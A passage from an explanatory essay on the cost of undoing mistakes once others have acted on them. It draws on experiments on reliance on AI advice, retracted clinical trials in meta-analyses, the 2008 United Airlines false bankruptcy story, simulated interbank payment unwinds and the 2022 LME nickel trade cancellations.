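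Participants without feedback noticed at least some of the mistakes. In the second experiment, they rated the assistant that was always wrong as making errors more often than the one that was always right. During the first four discussions, which covered questions they felt sure about, they also adopted false answers less often than true ones. But this did not make them more cautious in the final discussion.

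The fourth experiment gave every group feedback and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants adopted the model's answer in 83% of discussions and a human's in 65%. A good record made a clear difference only for the model. On the final question, participants followed the model 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

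A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, but people may rely more heavily on each one. In the first experiment, 96% of participants accepted a false final answer from an assistant that had been right four times. In the formula for undo cost, better accuracy reduces the number of actions to undo but may increase n, the number of decisions that depend on each action.

The assistants in these experiments were trying to persuade people, whereas a date on a schedule is just information. The one-line hints are more like the date, and they were less persuasive than the discussions. In the third experiment, 17% of participants adopted the final answer after a hint, compared with 42% after a discussion. But to adopt it, participants had to give up an answer they were confident about, whereas the site manager had no other delivery date in mind.

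The results also show a drawback of correcting mistakes silently. If a reconciler changes 8 June to 15 June without telling anyone, the manager may see the right date but never learn that the agent was wrong. A notice explaining the mistake provides the kind of feedback that made participants more careful. A general warning that the system can make mistakes is a poor substitute. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI errors, found that such reminders had the weakest and most mixed effects. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited.

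### After the assistant is gone

People who worked with a faulty agent may still make decisions differently after it is switched off. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed others with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new ones without help.

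The chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 21% while people were using it. But in the unaided tests after the discussions, accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, mostly because people got worse at spotting fakes. Accuracy in the unaided tests before the discussions did not change significantly. The decline might therefore be a temporary effect of having just used the chatbot rather than a lasting loss of skill.

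Before the study, the researchers removed the items that the chatbot misclassified, so participants were not learning its mistakes. The experiment shows that people's unaided judgment can change after they work with an accurate assistant. It doesn't measure whether they would keep repeating the errors of a biased one. The experiments by Jones and colleagues don't measure this either, because participants had an adviser in every discussion and never answered similar questions alone afterwards.

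### Changing a belief and reversing a decision

These experiments measured what people believed, inferred or answered. None asked participants to reverse a decision they had already carried out. Blanchard and colleagues list outcomes for 18 studies of people using AI, including accepting advice, choosing a car and copying text, and none of these involves reversing such a decision either. All 18 studies examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they checked its answers and only two whether they were sceptical of them.

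People can correct a belief without correcting the decision they based on it, or the reverse. The site manager might accept that the trusses are coming on 15 June but leave the crew where it is, because moving it back is expensive or the other job has found replacements. Or the manager might move the crew at once and still assume, a week later, that the roof will be finished by the 12th. The warehouse experiments could detect the lingering assumption but not the uncorrected decision. Their results therefore can't show how often people fail to repair a decision after a correction, and a large correction effect doesn't mean that people repaired their decisions.

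Because of the continued influence effect, n in the formula for undo cost can grow even after someone corrects a mistake, if people continue to reason from it. Suppose ten people receive the new truss date and each later makes four decisions that involve it. If 5% of those decisions are still based on 8 June, the firm has two more mistakes to repair. At the average repair cost in the original example, about $467, they would add about $930. The 5% is only illustrative, because the experiments measured references to a false claim, not the share of later decisions that went wrong.

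Researchers also made sure that participants in the correction groups received the correction. Outside the laboratory, people may never hear that something they relied on was wrong, and some medical reviews have remained uncorrected after the trials they used were retracted.

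## Corrections measured across whole populations: retracted trials and a false news story

When a medical journal retracts a clinical trial, it issues a public notice, and researchers can look up which later studies used the trial's results. When a false news story moves a share price, the denial is public and the exchange records every later price. In both cases the correction is easy to publish, so most of the harm that remains comes from other people having relied on the mistake.

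### Tracing 1,330 retracted trials

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question, and many reviews also pool the results in a meta-analysis. Medical associations use reviews to write treatment guidelines, so a trial can influence doctors who have never heard of it.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed this chain in the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in Retraction Watch, a database of retracted papers. Two citation databases listed 82,398 citations of these trials. The citing publications included 847 systematic reviews that had used a retracted trial's numbers in a meta-analysis.

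They then calculated each meta-analysis twice, first with the retracted trials and then without them, changing nothing else. They used the first calculation to check that they could reproduce the published result, generally to within 0.01, and they could for 3,902 of the 4,095 meta-analyses. The other 193 often came from reviews that had reported their data or methods incompletely.

### How many results changed

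Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, so a treatment that had looked better than the alternative now looked worse, or vice versa. Statistical significance, a conventional test of whether chance could easily explain a result, changed in 16.0%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. These percentages account for the many meta-analyses that shared a trial or came from the same review. The direction, the significance or both changed in 20.6%.

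Most results survived because other trials supported them. In the median meta-analysis, one trial in six had been retracted. Suppose five sound trials find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average, and a fraudulent sixth trial reports 22. If all six count equally, the combined result is 12 points, and removing the fraudulent trial lowers it to 10. With only one sound trial, the combined result would be 16. In line with this, Xu and colleagues found that the odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of ten studies as for one of 20 or more. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence.

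Some of the changes may have little to do with false data, because removing any trial makes a result less certain. When the researchers removed trials retracted for reasons other than data problems, significance changed in 16.0% of meta-analyses, compared with 15.7% for trials with data problems. The direction of the effect changed in 8.0% and 8.5%, respectively. In either case, someone has to redo the calculation to learn whether the conclusion holds.

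A smaller study of reviews in 25 leading medical journals gave similar results. According to CRESS, the French research institute whose staff led the study, the team recalculated 166 meta-analyses from 50 reviews. Statistical significance changed in 11% of them, and 96% of the new estimates lay within the original margin of error. But a review can contain several meta-analyses, and in 14% of the reviews a doctor would have interpreted at least one finding in the abstract differently.

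### From reviews to guidelines

Both the direction and the significance changed in 218 meta-analyses. These came from 68 reviews, and Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from those reviews.

This does not mean that 157 recommendations were wrong. One of the 68 reviews, from 2006, covered drugs for nausea after surgery. It had found a clear difference between two of the drugs using 19 trials, but the three trials that remained after the retracted ones were excluded showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline drew on the review but did not use that result. However, the guideline cited meta-analyses in describing the safety of such drugs as well established, and the review's comparison of dizziness between one drug and a placebo had depended entirely on retracted trials.

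In another case, a 2019 fertility guideline advised against offering a type of drug on its own because it was no better than the standard one. Without the retracted evidence, a meta-analysis behind this advice showed a small but statistically significant difference of 0.2 mature egg follicles per patient. Nobody could decide from the citation record alone whether that should change the advice, because that is a medical judgment.

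The count of 157 also leaves out guidelines in languages other than English and many that cited a retracted trial directly. The study did not measure how many doctors followed the affected advice or what happened to their patients.

Xu and colleagues write that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but this average covers only the 312 trials that reviews had used in a meta-analysis. No review had used the other 1,018, more than three-quarters of the total, in this way. Across all 1,330 trials, the average was 0.64 affected reviews per trial. An organisation that budgets for the average mistake would therefore set aside too much for most mistakes and far too little for a few.

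The next step in the chain was wider, with the 68 seriously affected reviews leading to 157 guideline documents, an average of 2.3 per review. These figures can't show that the consequences grow at a steady rate with each step, because the researchers looked for guidelines only where a review's result had changed substantially and did not follow the chain beyond the guidelines.

### How many reviews corrected themselves

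Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2022), in *Retracted randomized controlled trials were cited and not corrected in systematic reviews*, examined reviews and guidelines that had used a trial before its retraction. They found that 9 of 196 reviews and 2 of 43 guidelines, about 5% of each, had later corrected or retracted their results. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, state just after summarizing the VITALITY results that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. That figure does not come from VITALITY. Mo and colleagues credit another study, but the figure matches the 2022 results.

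The few corrections were also slow. *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews*, an earlier version with a smaller sample, reports a median time from retraction to correction of about 963 days, or more than two and a half years.

Leading journals did somewhat better than 5%. According to the French medical journal Prescrire, the study of 25 such journals first identified 61 reviews that had used a retracted study, and 11 of these (18%) had since been corrected or retracted. The rate varied, but in every sample, most of the affected reviews remained unchanged.

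An uncorrected review may still be right, since most meta-analyses kept their direction and significance, but its readers can't know this unless someone has checked. If about a fifth of results change direction or significance, a correction rate of 5% is probably too low to cover even the reviews that need correcting, though the two figures come from different samples.

Reviewers also went on using trials after journals had retracted them. Of the 847 reviews in VITALITY, 324 (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one trial they included. Kataoka and colleagues found 127 reviews and guidelines that had used an already retracted trial without any caution, and none was later corrected. The continued influence effect probably explains little of this. Xu and colleagues suggest that reviewers are unaware of retractions because they don't routinely check for them.

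The longer a trial's retraction is delayed, the more work comes to depend on the trial. The median trial in VITALITY stayed in the literature for 21 months before retraction, and a quarter stayed for about seven and a half years or more. Mo and colleagues report that the delay can exceed a decade for authors with many retractions. *Retracted randomized trials attributed to super-retractors and top-cited scientists with multiple retractions* (2025), a later analysis of the VITALITY trials, examines how much such authors contributed to the retracted trials. One author's mistakes may take less work to deal with together, as with the truss and window dates, because a single review may have used several of that author's trials.

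### The work of finding and checking

Citations are an unusually good record of which research later work relied on. Researchers are expected to name every source they use, public databases list both the papers a study cites and the papers that cite it, and a meta-analysis usually includes the numbers it took from each trial.

Even with this record, the work took dozens of trained people. Thirteen students screened the citations from one database, while a keyword filter narrowed down the other's. Sixty volunteers, who had to reach 90% accuracy in two rounds of training, then copied out the data for each meta-analysis. They worked in two separate groups so the researchers could compare results, and three specialists redid the calculations. There was only about one affected review for every 97 citations. At 30 seconds per citation, the screening alone would take nearly 690 hours.

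In the formula for undo cost, this work falls under F (finding) and nC (checking). Most of the results checked did not change in direction or significance, so much of the work went into results that turned out to need no major repair.

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, is making it easier to find which of its reviews include a retracted trial. It matches the Retraction Watch database, which anyone can use, against its own database of trials. It plans to automate more of this work and to alert authors when a journal retracts a study they have used.

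Checking is harder to automate. Cochrane says that authors can't simply delete a retracted study from a review. They may need to redo the statistics, reassess how certain the evidence is and rewrite the text. They would also need to search for new studies, because readers take a new publication date to mean that the review is up to date. The people who developed Cochrane's guidance also couldn't agree on when a review itself needs retracting. Some thought it was enough if 15% of the data came from a retracted study, others wanted more than 50%, and others thought that including retracted data should rarely be a sufficient reason on its own.

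In the meantime, Cochrane adds a note to each affected review, warning readers that it includes a retracted study and that an assessment is under way. This form of compensation takes little work. It doesn't repair the review, but it may keep readers from basing new decisions on it before the assessment is finished.

### An old bankruptcy story

A share price can recover much faster than a medical review because many people watch the price and can make money by correcting it. The best-documented test was an accident on 8 September 2008, when investors briefly believed that United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy.

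The airline's parent company had in fact gone bankrupt in December 2002, and the *Chicago Tribune* reported it then. Nearly six years later, the story was still on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. According to the Los Angeles Times' *United it fell*, the trouble began when someone came across it while looking up airline cancellation policies late one night. A link to the story then appeared in the newspaper's list of popular business stories. Cohen (2008) explains in *Update on United Airlines story* that Google's crawler, a program that scans websites for new pages, found the link at 10:36 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday 6 September. The link had not been there 19 minutes earlier, so the crawler followed it as a new one.

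Google News gave the story a 2008 date, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The story was then online for about 33 hours without doing harm. On Monday morning, a researcher at a financial information firm found it and sent a summary to subscribers through Bloomberg, whose terminals many traders use.

The story had no date clearly tying it to 2002, but an informed reader could have seen that something was wrong because it gave the share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what happened next from press reports. All times are approximate and in Eastern time.

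| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, close | Last price before the story spread | $12.30 |
| Monday, 10:53 | Researcher sends out the summary | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | Lowest price | $3.00 |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq, the stock exchange, halts trading | $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports the airline's denial | no trading |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg explains that the story dates from 2002 | no trading |
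| 12:30 | Trading resumes | $11.25 |
| 4:00 | Close | $10.92 |

Accounts of the correction differ. The Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008) reports that the false headline was corrected within four minutes. On either account, the denial was public for about an hour or more before trading resumed. Yet the shares ended the day 11.2% below Friday's close.

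Decisions based on the story also affected airlines it wasn't about. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell by between 26% and 32% at their lowest that morning. Investors may have reasoned that whatever had bankrupted United would hurt its competitors too. At the lowest prices, the five airlines had lost about $3.5 billion in market value. This is not an undo cost, because it applies the lowest price to every share, including those that nobody sold.

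### Estimating the price without the story

A fall of 11.2% doesn't prove that the false story still had an effect, since the shares might have fallen that day anyway. Carvalho and colleagues therefore estimated what the price would have been without the story. They used six months of prices, recorded every 15 minutes up to the Friday before, to relate United's return to three others:

United's return = c + β₁ × stock market return + β₂ × airline industry return + β₃ × oil price return + e

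The first three returns and the return on oil are measured above the interest on a safe investment. The constant c and the three β values come from the data, and e is whatever the other terms don't explain. For example, β₁ was about 1.9, so if the stock market rose 1% and nothing else changed, the model would predict a rise of about 1.9% in United's shares.

The researchers then started from Friday's closing price and applied the model's predicted return for each 15 minutes after the story appeared. Because the stock market, the worldwide airline index and the oil price barely reacted to the story, the resulting path shows roughly where United's shares would have gone without it. Each 15-minute prediction was typically off by about 1.3%, and these errors accumulate. By the end of the third day, a price would have to be about a fifth below the predicted path to fall outside two standard errors,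 a common threshold for ruling out chance.

United's shares stayed below that range until the end of the third trading day. Over the rest of the first week, they averaged 19% below the predicted price and were at times 25% below it. They reached the predicted price on the seventh trading day, 16 September, and from then until 24 September the average difference was 0.3%. This close match is good evidence that the model worked and that the earlier gap was real. The other four airlines followed a similar but weaker pattern.

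Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014), in *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?*, also found that United's shares lagged, but they found that other airlines and United's suppliers rebounded quickly. Carvalho and colleagues attribute the difference to Marshall and colleagues' use of broad industry indices instead of individual airlines' share prices.

The reason United's price stayed low is less clear. Carvalho and colleagues considered whether the disruption had driven away traders and made the shares harder to sell, which would lower their value. But trading volume was normal or higher in the following days, and the gap between buying and selling prices was close to its average. Another theory was that investors had become unsure which news about United to believe and wanted a lower price to compensate. In that case, the shares should also have shown unusually large price swings and a tendency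 towards sharp falls, but neither appeared after the first day.

A third possible explanation is that investors feared JPMorgan Chase, on which United depended, would demand security from United. JPMorgan was demanding security for its loans to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed a week after the story. But the results hardly changed when the researchers added the share prices of financial companies to the model. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011) leaves the question unanswered.

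Their estimate depends on the assumption that the story and its correction cancel out. If the story instead made investors think harder about a real risk of bankruptcy, some of the fall was a reasonable change of mind, but a lasting change of mind would not have disappeared within seven trading days. The model also explained only about 40% of the variation in United's returns before the event, so other news about the airline could account for part of the gap.

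Two hoaxes suggest that the result was not unique. In 1999, a fake takeover report raised Pairgain Technologies' share price by more than 30%. In 2000, a fake press release cut Emulex's by more than 58%. Each hoax was reportedly exposed the day it appeared, but Pairgain still closed up 10.3% and Emulex down 6.5%. *Fake News*, by Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, examined a larger set of fraudulent articles promoting shares and found a temporary effect on the prices of small companies and none on those of large ones. It also found that investors reacted less to legitimate news after they learned of the fraud.

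United's share price took about a week to recover, while the few medical reviews that were corrected took a median of more than two and a half years. This supports part of the argument for loose coupling, that people will correct themselves if a decision stays open and they have a reason to keep checking it. Traders can revise a share price whenever the market is open, and anyone who thinks it is too low has a reason to buy. Researchers have much less to gain from rechecking an old review they wrote.

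### Trades that nobody reversed

The price recovery did not help people who had already sold. Nasdaq let all trades between 10:55 and 11:08 stand and allowed no appeal, the Los Angeles Times reported. Another exchange reversed a single trade made at one cent, according to ABC7 New York. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at $3 received $3,000 for shares worth $10,920 by the end of the day, and the buyer gained the $7,920 difference.

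Reversing these trades would have moved the loss to other people. Someone who bought shares at $3 could have sold them at $8 a few minutes later, and would then have had to return shares that another person owned. Nasdaq could have cancelled the second sale too, but the second buyer might also have sold the shares or used them to secure a loan.

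## Simulations of reversing interbank payments

Nasdaq let the panicked sales of United shares stand, even though a false story had prompted them. Some interbank payment systems used to have the opposite rule. If a bank couldn't pay what it owed at the end of the day, the system would delete that day's payments to and from it, even though other banks and their customers might already have used the money. CHIPS, a private US network for large dollar payments, relied on this rule until 1990 but never had to apply it. Economists have instead simulated the consequences, often with records of real payments.

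### Paying only the difference

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, money has to move between the banks. Under net settlement, banks exchange payment messages all day but move money only at the end, when each bank pays or receives its overall balance. If one bank sends another $100 million in payments and receives $95 million, it can settle all of them with $5 million. Banks saved money this way because the reserves they used for settlement earned no interest.

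Until settlement, however, a payment message is only a promise. Many banks treated it as money anyway, which is a clear case of semantic coupling. Chakravorti's *Analysis of Systemic Risk in the Payments System* (1996) quotes the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as observing that competition had made it common for CHIPS members to give customers immediate access to incoming funds.

If a bank can't pay its balance, the system may carry out an unwind, which deletes every payment to and from that bank and recalculates what the others owe. Shen (1997), in *Settlement Risk in Large-Value Payments Systems*, gives an example with three banks. Cedar sends Ash $20 million during the day. Ash sends Cedar $10 million and Birch $15 million, and Birch sends Ash $10 million. Each bank has $2 million available for settlement. The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars.

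| Bank | Payments received | Payments sent | Balance | Balance without Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30 | 25 | +5 | −5 |
| Birch | 15 | 10 | +5 | +5 |
| Cedar | 10 | 20 | −10 | none |

Cedar owes $10 million and has only $2 million, so the system deletes all payments to and from Cedar. Ash loses the $20 million from Cedar and no longer has to pay Cedar $10 million. Ash had expected to receive $5 million overall but now owes $5 million, which it can't pay either. The system then deletes Ash's payments too, and no payments remain. Birch loses the $5 million it was about to receive, even though it never dealt with Cedar.

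An $8 million shortfall at one bank has therefore cancelled all $55 million of the day's payments. An $8 million loan to Cedar would have saved all of them. After the first deletion, a $3 million loan to Ash would still have saved the $25 million of payments between Ash and Birch.

### Money that customers had already used

The cost of an unwind also depends on whether customers have already moved the money. In an example from Gilbert's *Payments System Risk* (1989), a customer of bank A sends $25 to a customer of bank B, and A then defaults. If the money is still in the customer's account, B can take it back and is no worse off. If the customer has already sent it on to someone at bank C, B may be unable to recover it. Gilbert noted that the law on this was unclear at the time. If B can't recover the $25, it goes bankrupt, because it can absorb a loss of only $10.

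Records of payments between banks don't show whether the customer who received the $25 or another customer of B sent money on to C. To estimate its loss, B also needs to know which customers have withdrawn money and whether they can return it.

Banks can face other costs even if their customers return everything. Shen notes that a bank may have completed its side of a deal through another payment system, for example by delivering yen in exchange for dollars it won't receive. Banks may also have to renegotiate the deals behind the deleted payments, and prices may have moved in the meantime. By 1997, unwinding a typical day on CHIPS would have reversed more than 200,000 transactions worth over $1.2 trillion.

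### Humphrey's simulation

The economist David Humphrey published the first simulation of such a chain in 1986, using CHIPS records. He assumed that one large member couldn't settle, deleted its payments and recalculated the other members' balances. *Estimating Settlement Risk and the Potential for Contagion in Canada's Automated Clearing* (Northcott, 2002) reports that Humphrey counted another bank as failing if its balance worsened by at least the amount of its capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, and it ended up owing money. He then deleted that bank's payments and repeated the process until no more banks failed.

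Under this rule, Ash would fail if it had $10 million of capital or less, because its balance fell by $10 million and ended below zero. Birch would survive the first round whatever its capital, because its balance didn't change.

In Humphrey's first simulation, 37.3% of the institutions failed after the original default. CHIPS had about 140 members in the late 1980s, so the same share would have been about 50 banks. Gilbert reports that some banks that ran short of funds in these simulations had not dealt directly with the bank that defaulted first. CHIPS carried an average of $555 billion in payments a day in 1987, so a chain of failures that cancelled a tenth of a day's payments would have removed over $55 billion.

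Northcott points out several weaknesses. Humphrey ran only three simulations, on two days of data, and assumed that banks recovered nothing from their customers or from the failed bank's remaining assets. He also gave no particular reason for using capital to decide which banks failed. Capital is a poor measure of whether a bank can find cash by the evening, since a bank with plenty of capital may have lent out most of its money, and one with little capital may be able to borrow.

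### Shorter chains in other countries

*Systemic risk in the netting system* (Angelini, Maresca and Russo, 1996) applied a similar method to Italian data, simulating the default of each participant on each of 21 business days. Another bank failed if its balance worsened by more than its capital in one version, or by more than its liquid assets (those it could quickly turn into cash) in the other. Northcott reports that the default of a major participant caused only 0.3% of the remaining banks to fail.

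Later studies mostly agree with the Italian results. Kuussaari's 1996 simulation of Finnish payments found that one bank's failure could cause serious problems for others but was unlikely to set off a series of failures. *Systemic risk in the Danish interbank netting system* also found a low risk. Galos (2005) took payments that European banks had settled individually, simulated settling them through net systems with and without safeguards, and found that one bank's failure could have rather little effect on other banks' solvency. Northcott found that the Canadian system she studied could spread failures very little, if at all.

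The failure rule probably doesn't explain why Humphrey's chain was so much longer. The Italian test based on capital was, if anything, easier to fail, because a bank could fail it without also ending up owing money. A more likely explanation is that the payments in Humphrey's simulation were larger relative to the banks' capital. CHIPS handled many payments from foreign exchange trading, which had grown much faster than banks' capital. Shen notes that a day's trading was roughly equal to the capital of one large US bank in the 1970s, but exceeded the combined capital of the top 100 by 1996.

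A modest change in the size of payments can determine whether a bank fails. If Ash had $8 million of capital, its $10 million loss would make it fail under Humphrey's rule. If every payment were a quarter smaller, Ash would lose $7.5 million and survive. Northcott found a similar effect in Canada, where reducing all payments by 25% greatly reduced a risk that was already small.

How easily bank failures spread also depends on the pattern of links between banks. In a theoretical model by Allen and Gale, which Northcott summarises, failures spread less easily if every bank is linked to all the others. For example, ten banks with $5 million of capital each can survive a $30 million loss if they share it equally, but if the whole loss falls on one of them, that bank fails and passes on some of the loss.

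Surviving banks may also recover some of their money. In Furfine's 1999 study of lending between US banks, the failure of the most significant bank caused up to 3% of the others to fail if they recovered nothing, and none if they recovered 95%. That study covered loans rather than deleted payments, but it shows how much Humphrey's assumption of no recovery could lengthen a chain of failures. The simulations covered different countries, years and rules, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much each factor contributed to the gap between 37.3% and 0.3%.

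The Italian averages also hide large differences between banks and between days. On an average day, only 4% of participants could cause another bank to fail, but 20% could do so on at least one of the 21 days. Someone who tested a few reversals on a quiet day could easily have concluded that they were always harmless.

### Why these reversals compound

In an unwind, deleting one bank's payments can force the system to delete another's. Ash could afford its payments to Birch only because Cedar was paying Ash. Deleting Cedar's payments left Ash unable to make its own, so the system had to delete those too. By contrast, when a journal retracts a trial that three reviews have used, all three may need correcting, but correcting one doesn't make the next harder to correct.

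Reversals in an unwind compound in the strict sense, because each one can add new payments to the list of those to be reversed. The earlier formula for undoing several actions assumed a fixed list. As in the branching calculation, the outcome depends on how many other failures each failure causes on average, and capital and spare cash can keep that number well below one.

The compounding happens even with complete records. The payment system records every message between banks, so it can find the affected balances immediately and recalculate them with simple arithmetic. A complete dependency graph would have shown the operators how far the chain would spread, but Ash would still have been $3 million short.

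### How banks might respond

These simulations show how a chain forms under stated rules, but they usually assume that everyone behaves as before. In practice, central banks lend money to stop chains. In November 1985, a computer failure left the Bank of New York unable to settle, and the Federal Reserve lent it $22.6 billion, Chakravorti reports. The Federal Reserve also supplied large amounts of money after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when several large banks stopped operating. According to Money and Banking, an economics blog, banks had been using each dollar of reserves about 125 times a day, but funds sent to closed banks got stuck there.

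These responses suggest that simulations without a lender can overstate the length of a chain. Banks can also worsen the disruption by protecting themselves. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, modelled a cyber attack that impairs one of the five most active US banks. On average, the attack affected 38% of the payment network. When the model also let banks hoard cash out of uncertainty, the payments not made could total more than 2.5 times daily US economic output.

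This model interrupted payments rather than deleting them, so the 38% isn't comparable with Humphrey's 37.3%. But it shows that assumptions about behaviour can greatly change the result. There is some evidence that banks do change their behaviour under stress. *When It Rains, It Pours* (2025) found signs that banks settled payments strategically during a period of high uncertainty, and that their reserves fluctuated more. None of this shows how banks would have behaved in an unwind on CHIPS, where they would have had only a few hours to find replacement funds.

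### Restricting reversal

Payment systems dealt with this risk mainly by making reversals rarer or impossible. In October 1990, CHIPS introduced loss-sharing, under which the remaining members cover a failed member's debt. Members also provide collateral, which the system can sell if they don't pay. In Shen's example of loss-sharing, Dates Bank fails owing $75 million. Of the 100 other members, 50 had each agreed to let Dates owe them up to $20 million, and the other 50 up to $10 million. Those with the higher limit pay $1 million each and the rest pay $500,000 each, which covers the debt.

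The other members lose $75 million, but they know their maximum loss before the day starts, and nobody has to delete a payment. Members also have a reason to set careful limits, because a bank that allows more credit pays a larger share. At first, CHIPS kept unwinding as a last resort in case the members' shares did not cover the loss. Canada went further and, in August 2012, repealed the unwinding rules of the system that Northcott had studied. Labelle and Taylor simulated defaults under the new rules in *Removal of the Unwinding Provisions in the Automated Clearing Settlement System* (2014) and found that the surviving banks could manage the extra payments.

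Real-time gross settlement removes the need for an unwind by settling each payment in full as soon as it arrives, provided the sender has the funds. The payment is then final. The Federal Reserve's Fedwire works this way. But banks need far more cash during the day. In Shen's example, net settlement would have worked if Cedar had had $10 million. To settle each payment separately without delay, Ash could need $25 million, Birch $10 million and Cedar $20 million.

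Banks that don't have enough cash have to wait to make payments. In the 1990s, at least 45% of payments in the Swiss gross settlement system were delayed on an average day because of a lack of funds. According to a summary in *The Economics of Payments*, each bank also has an incentive to delay its own payments when borrowing during the day is expensive, even though this is inefficient for the banks as a group.

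CHIPS now combines the two methods. It holds payments in a queue, offsets them against one another and settles them continuously through the day, and each settlement is final. The Clearing House (2026), which operates CHIPS, reports that the system settles $26 in payments for every $1 that members put in. The queue is a form of staging, and banks can safely release money to customers once a payment leaves it.

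Technical finality would offer little protection if a court could later cancel the payments, so the European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), known as the Settlement Finality Directive, gives finality legal force. The European Parliament's *Banks* (1998), a summary of the law, explains that the directive makes netting legally valid and transfer orders irrevocable once they have entered a system. The directive also prevents insolvency proceedings from applying retroactively, so if a bank becomes insolvent on Tuesday, a court can't use the insolvency to cancel payments the bank made through the system on Monday.

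### What finality costs

A payment can be final even if it was a mistake. Suppose the building firm's purchasing agent sends the bracket seller $10,000 instead of $1,000. The European Union law allows people to claim money back after fraud or a technical error, but only if the claim doesn't revoke the original order or unwind the netting. The firm therefore has to ask the seller for a new payment of $9,000, which is a form of compensation. The firm may have to sue if the seller refuses, and may never get the money back if the seller has spent it and gone bankrupt.

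Finality therefore keeps the loss with the firm and the seller instead of passing it to people the seller has since paid. In the formula for undo cost, R could rise to $9,000 plus legal fees, but nobody has to find, check or reverse the seller's later payments. The firm may do worse than if it could take the money back, but the other businesses can rely on the payments they have received.

The firm couldn't make the truss date final in the same way. A payment system's rules can determine who owns the money, but declaring 8 June final wouldn't make the trusses arrive before 15 June. The firm could instead promise to cover the losses of anyone who relied on a posted date, much as CHIPS members agreed to cover one another's debts. That wouldn't reduce the $1,400 in repairs, but it would give anyone who had relied on the wrong date a reason to come forward, which might save the firm much of the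 $90 it spent looking for them.

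## Three case reports: cancelled metal trades, wrong credit scores and invented court citations

Economists could only simulate an unwind on CHIPS, but the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled a morning's trades on 8 March 2022. The lawsuits and investigation that followed show who lost money. Similar records exist for three weeks of wrong credit scores at Equifax and for 2025 court rulings containing invented quotations. No AI agent caused any of these errors. The first came from a market in crisis, the second from ordinary software and the third from people who used AI tools for legal research and drafting. But in each case an institution took back its own output within weeks at most, after other people had acted on it.

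### Nickel trades on the London Metal Exchange

In the exchange's main nickel contract, a buyer and a seller agree today on a price for metal that the seller will deliver in three months. If the price then rises, the seller has promised metal for less than it is worth. The exchange's clearing house, which stands between the two, therefore makes a margin call, which is a demand for money from the losing side. A firm that had agreed to sell 60 tonnes at $30,000 a tonne would be $3 million behind if the price reached $80,000. It could pay the margin or buy nickel to get out of the contract, but buying would push the price up further and increase the margin calls on every other seller.

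The price more than tripled between Friday 4 March and Tuesday 8 March 2022, according to the *Final Notice* (2025) on the exchange from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It was $50,300 on Monday evening. The exchange had price bands, which automatically rejected trades at prices outside a set range. Staff in Hong Kong, who ran the market overnight, believed that their most important job was to let genuine trades through. They switched the bands off at about 4:49 a.m. London time on Tuesday, when the price was $60,000. The price reached $101,365 at 6:08 and had fallen back to near $80,000 by 6:33. Managers in London suspended trading at 8:15.

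Later that day, the exchange cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth an estimated $12 billion according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024). Like the transactions that Korth and colleagues called "committed erroneously", the trades were valid when people made them, and the reason for undoing them came from outside the trades. They had not resulted from typing errors or faulty software.

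The exchange said it cancelled the trades because they had taken place in a disorderly market. The FCA estimated that margin calls at a price of $80,000 would have totalled about $20 billion, nearly four times the record set on Monday morning, and would probably have made several members default. According to LexisNexis' *Court of Appeal (England and Wales) upholds LME nickel trade cancellations* (2025), the court later took a similar view, that letting the trades stand would have been a real threat to the international metals market.

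The exchange used mass cancellation to prevent a chain of defaults, but in Humphrey's simulation of CHIPS, mass cancellation caused one. Deleting Cedar's payments removed money that Ash needed to pay Birch, whereas cancelling the nickel trades removed debts that members might have been unable to pay. Reversing many transactions at once can therefore cause losses to spread if people were relying on the transactions for money, or stop losses from spreading if people owed money because of them.

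### Positions that the cancellation left in place

The cancellation covered trades from midnight onward, so Monday's trades stood. Suppose a trader bought 60 tonnes on Monday evening at $50,000 a tonne and sold them on Tuesday morning at $80,000, for an expected profit of $1.8 million. The exchange cancelled the sale but not the purchase. The trader was left with a contract for 60 tonnes that they hadn't meant to keep and couldn't resell on the exchange until the nickel market reopened on 16 March.

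Traders could have had the same problem with contracts made elsewhere. An exchange can cancel trades on its own market, but a private contract between two companies would normally stand. A trader who had sold nickel on the exchange that morning and bought the same amount privately to match would have lost the sale but still been bound by the purchase.

The exchange also could not have made a list of such contracts. The FCA found that large private positions, interacting with trading on the exchange, were the main cause of the price swings, and that the exchange could not see these positions at the time. The exchange has since required weekly reports of them. Private positions affected the exchange's prices and those prices affected private decisions, so the unrecorded dependency ran in both directions.

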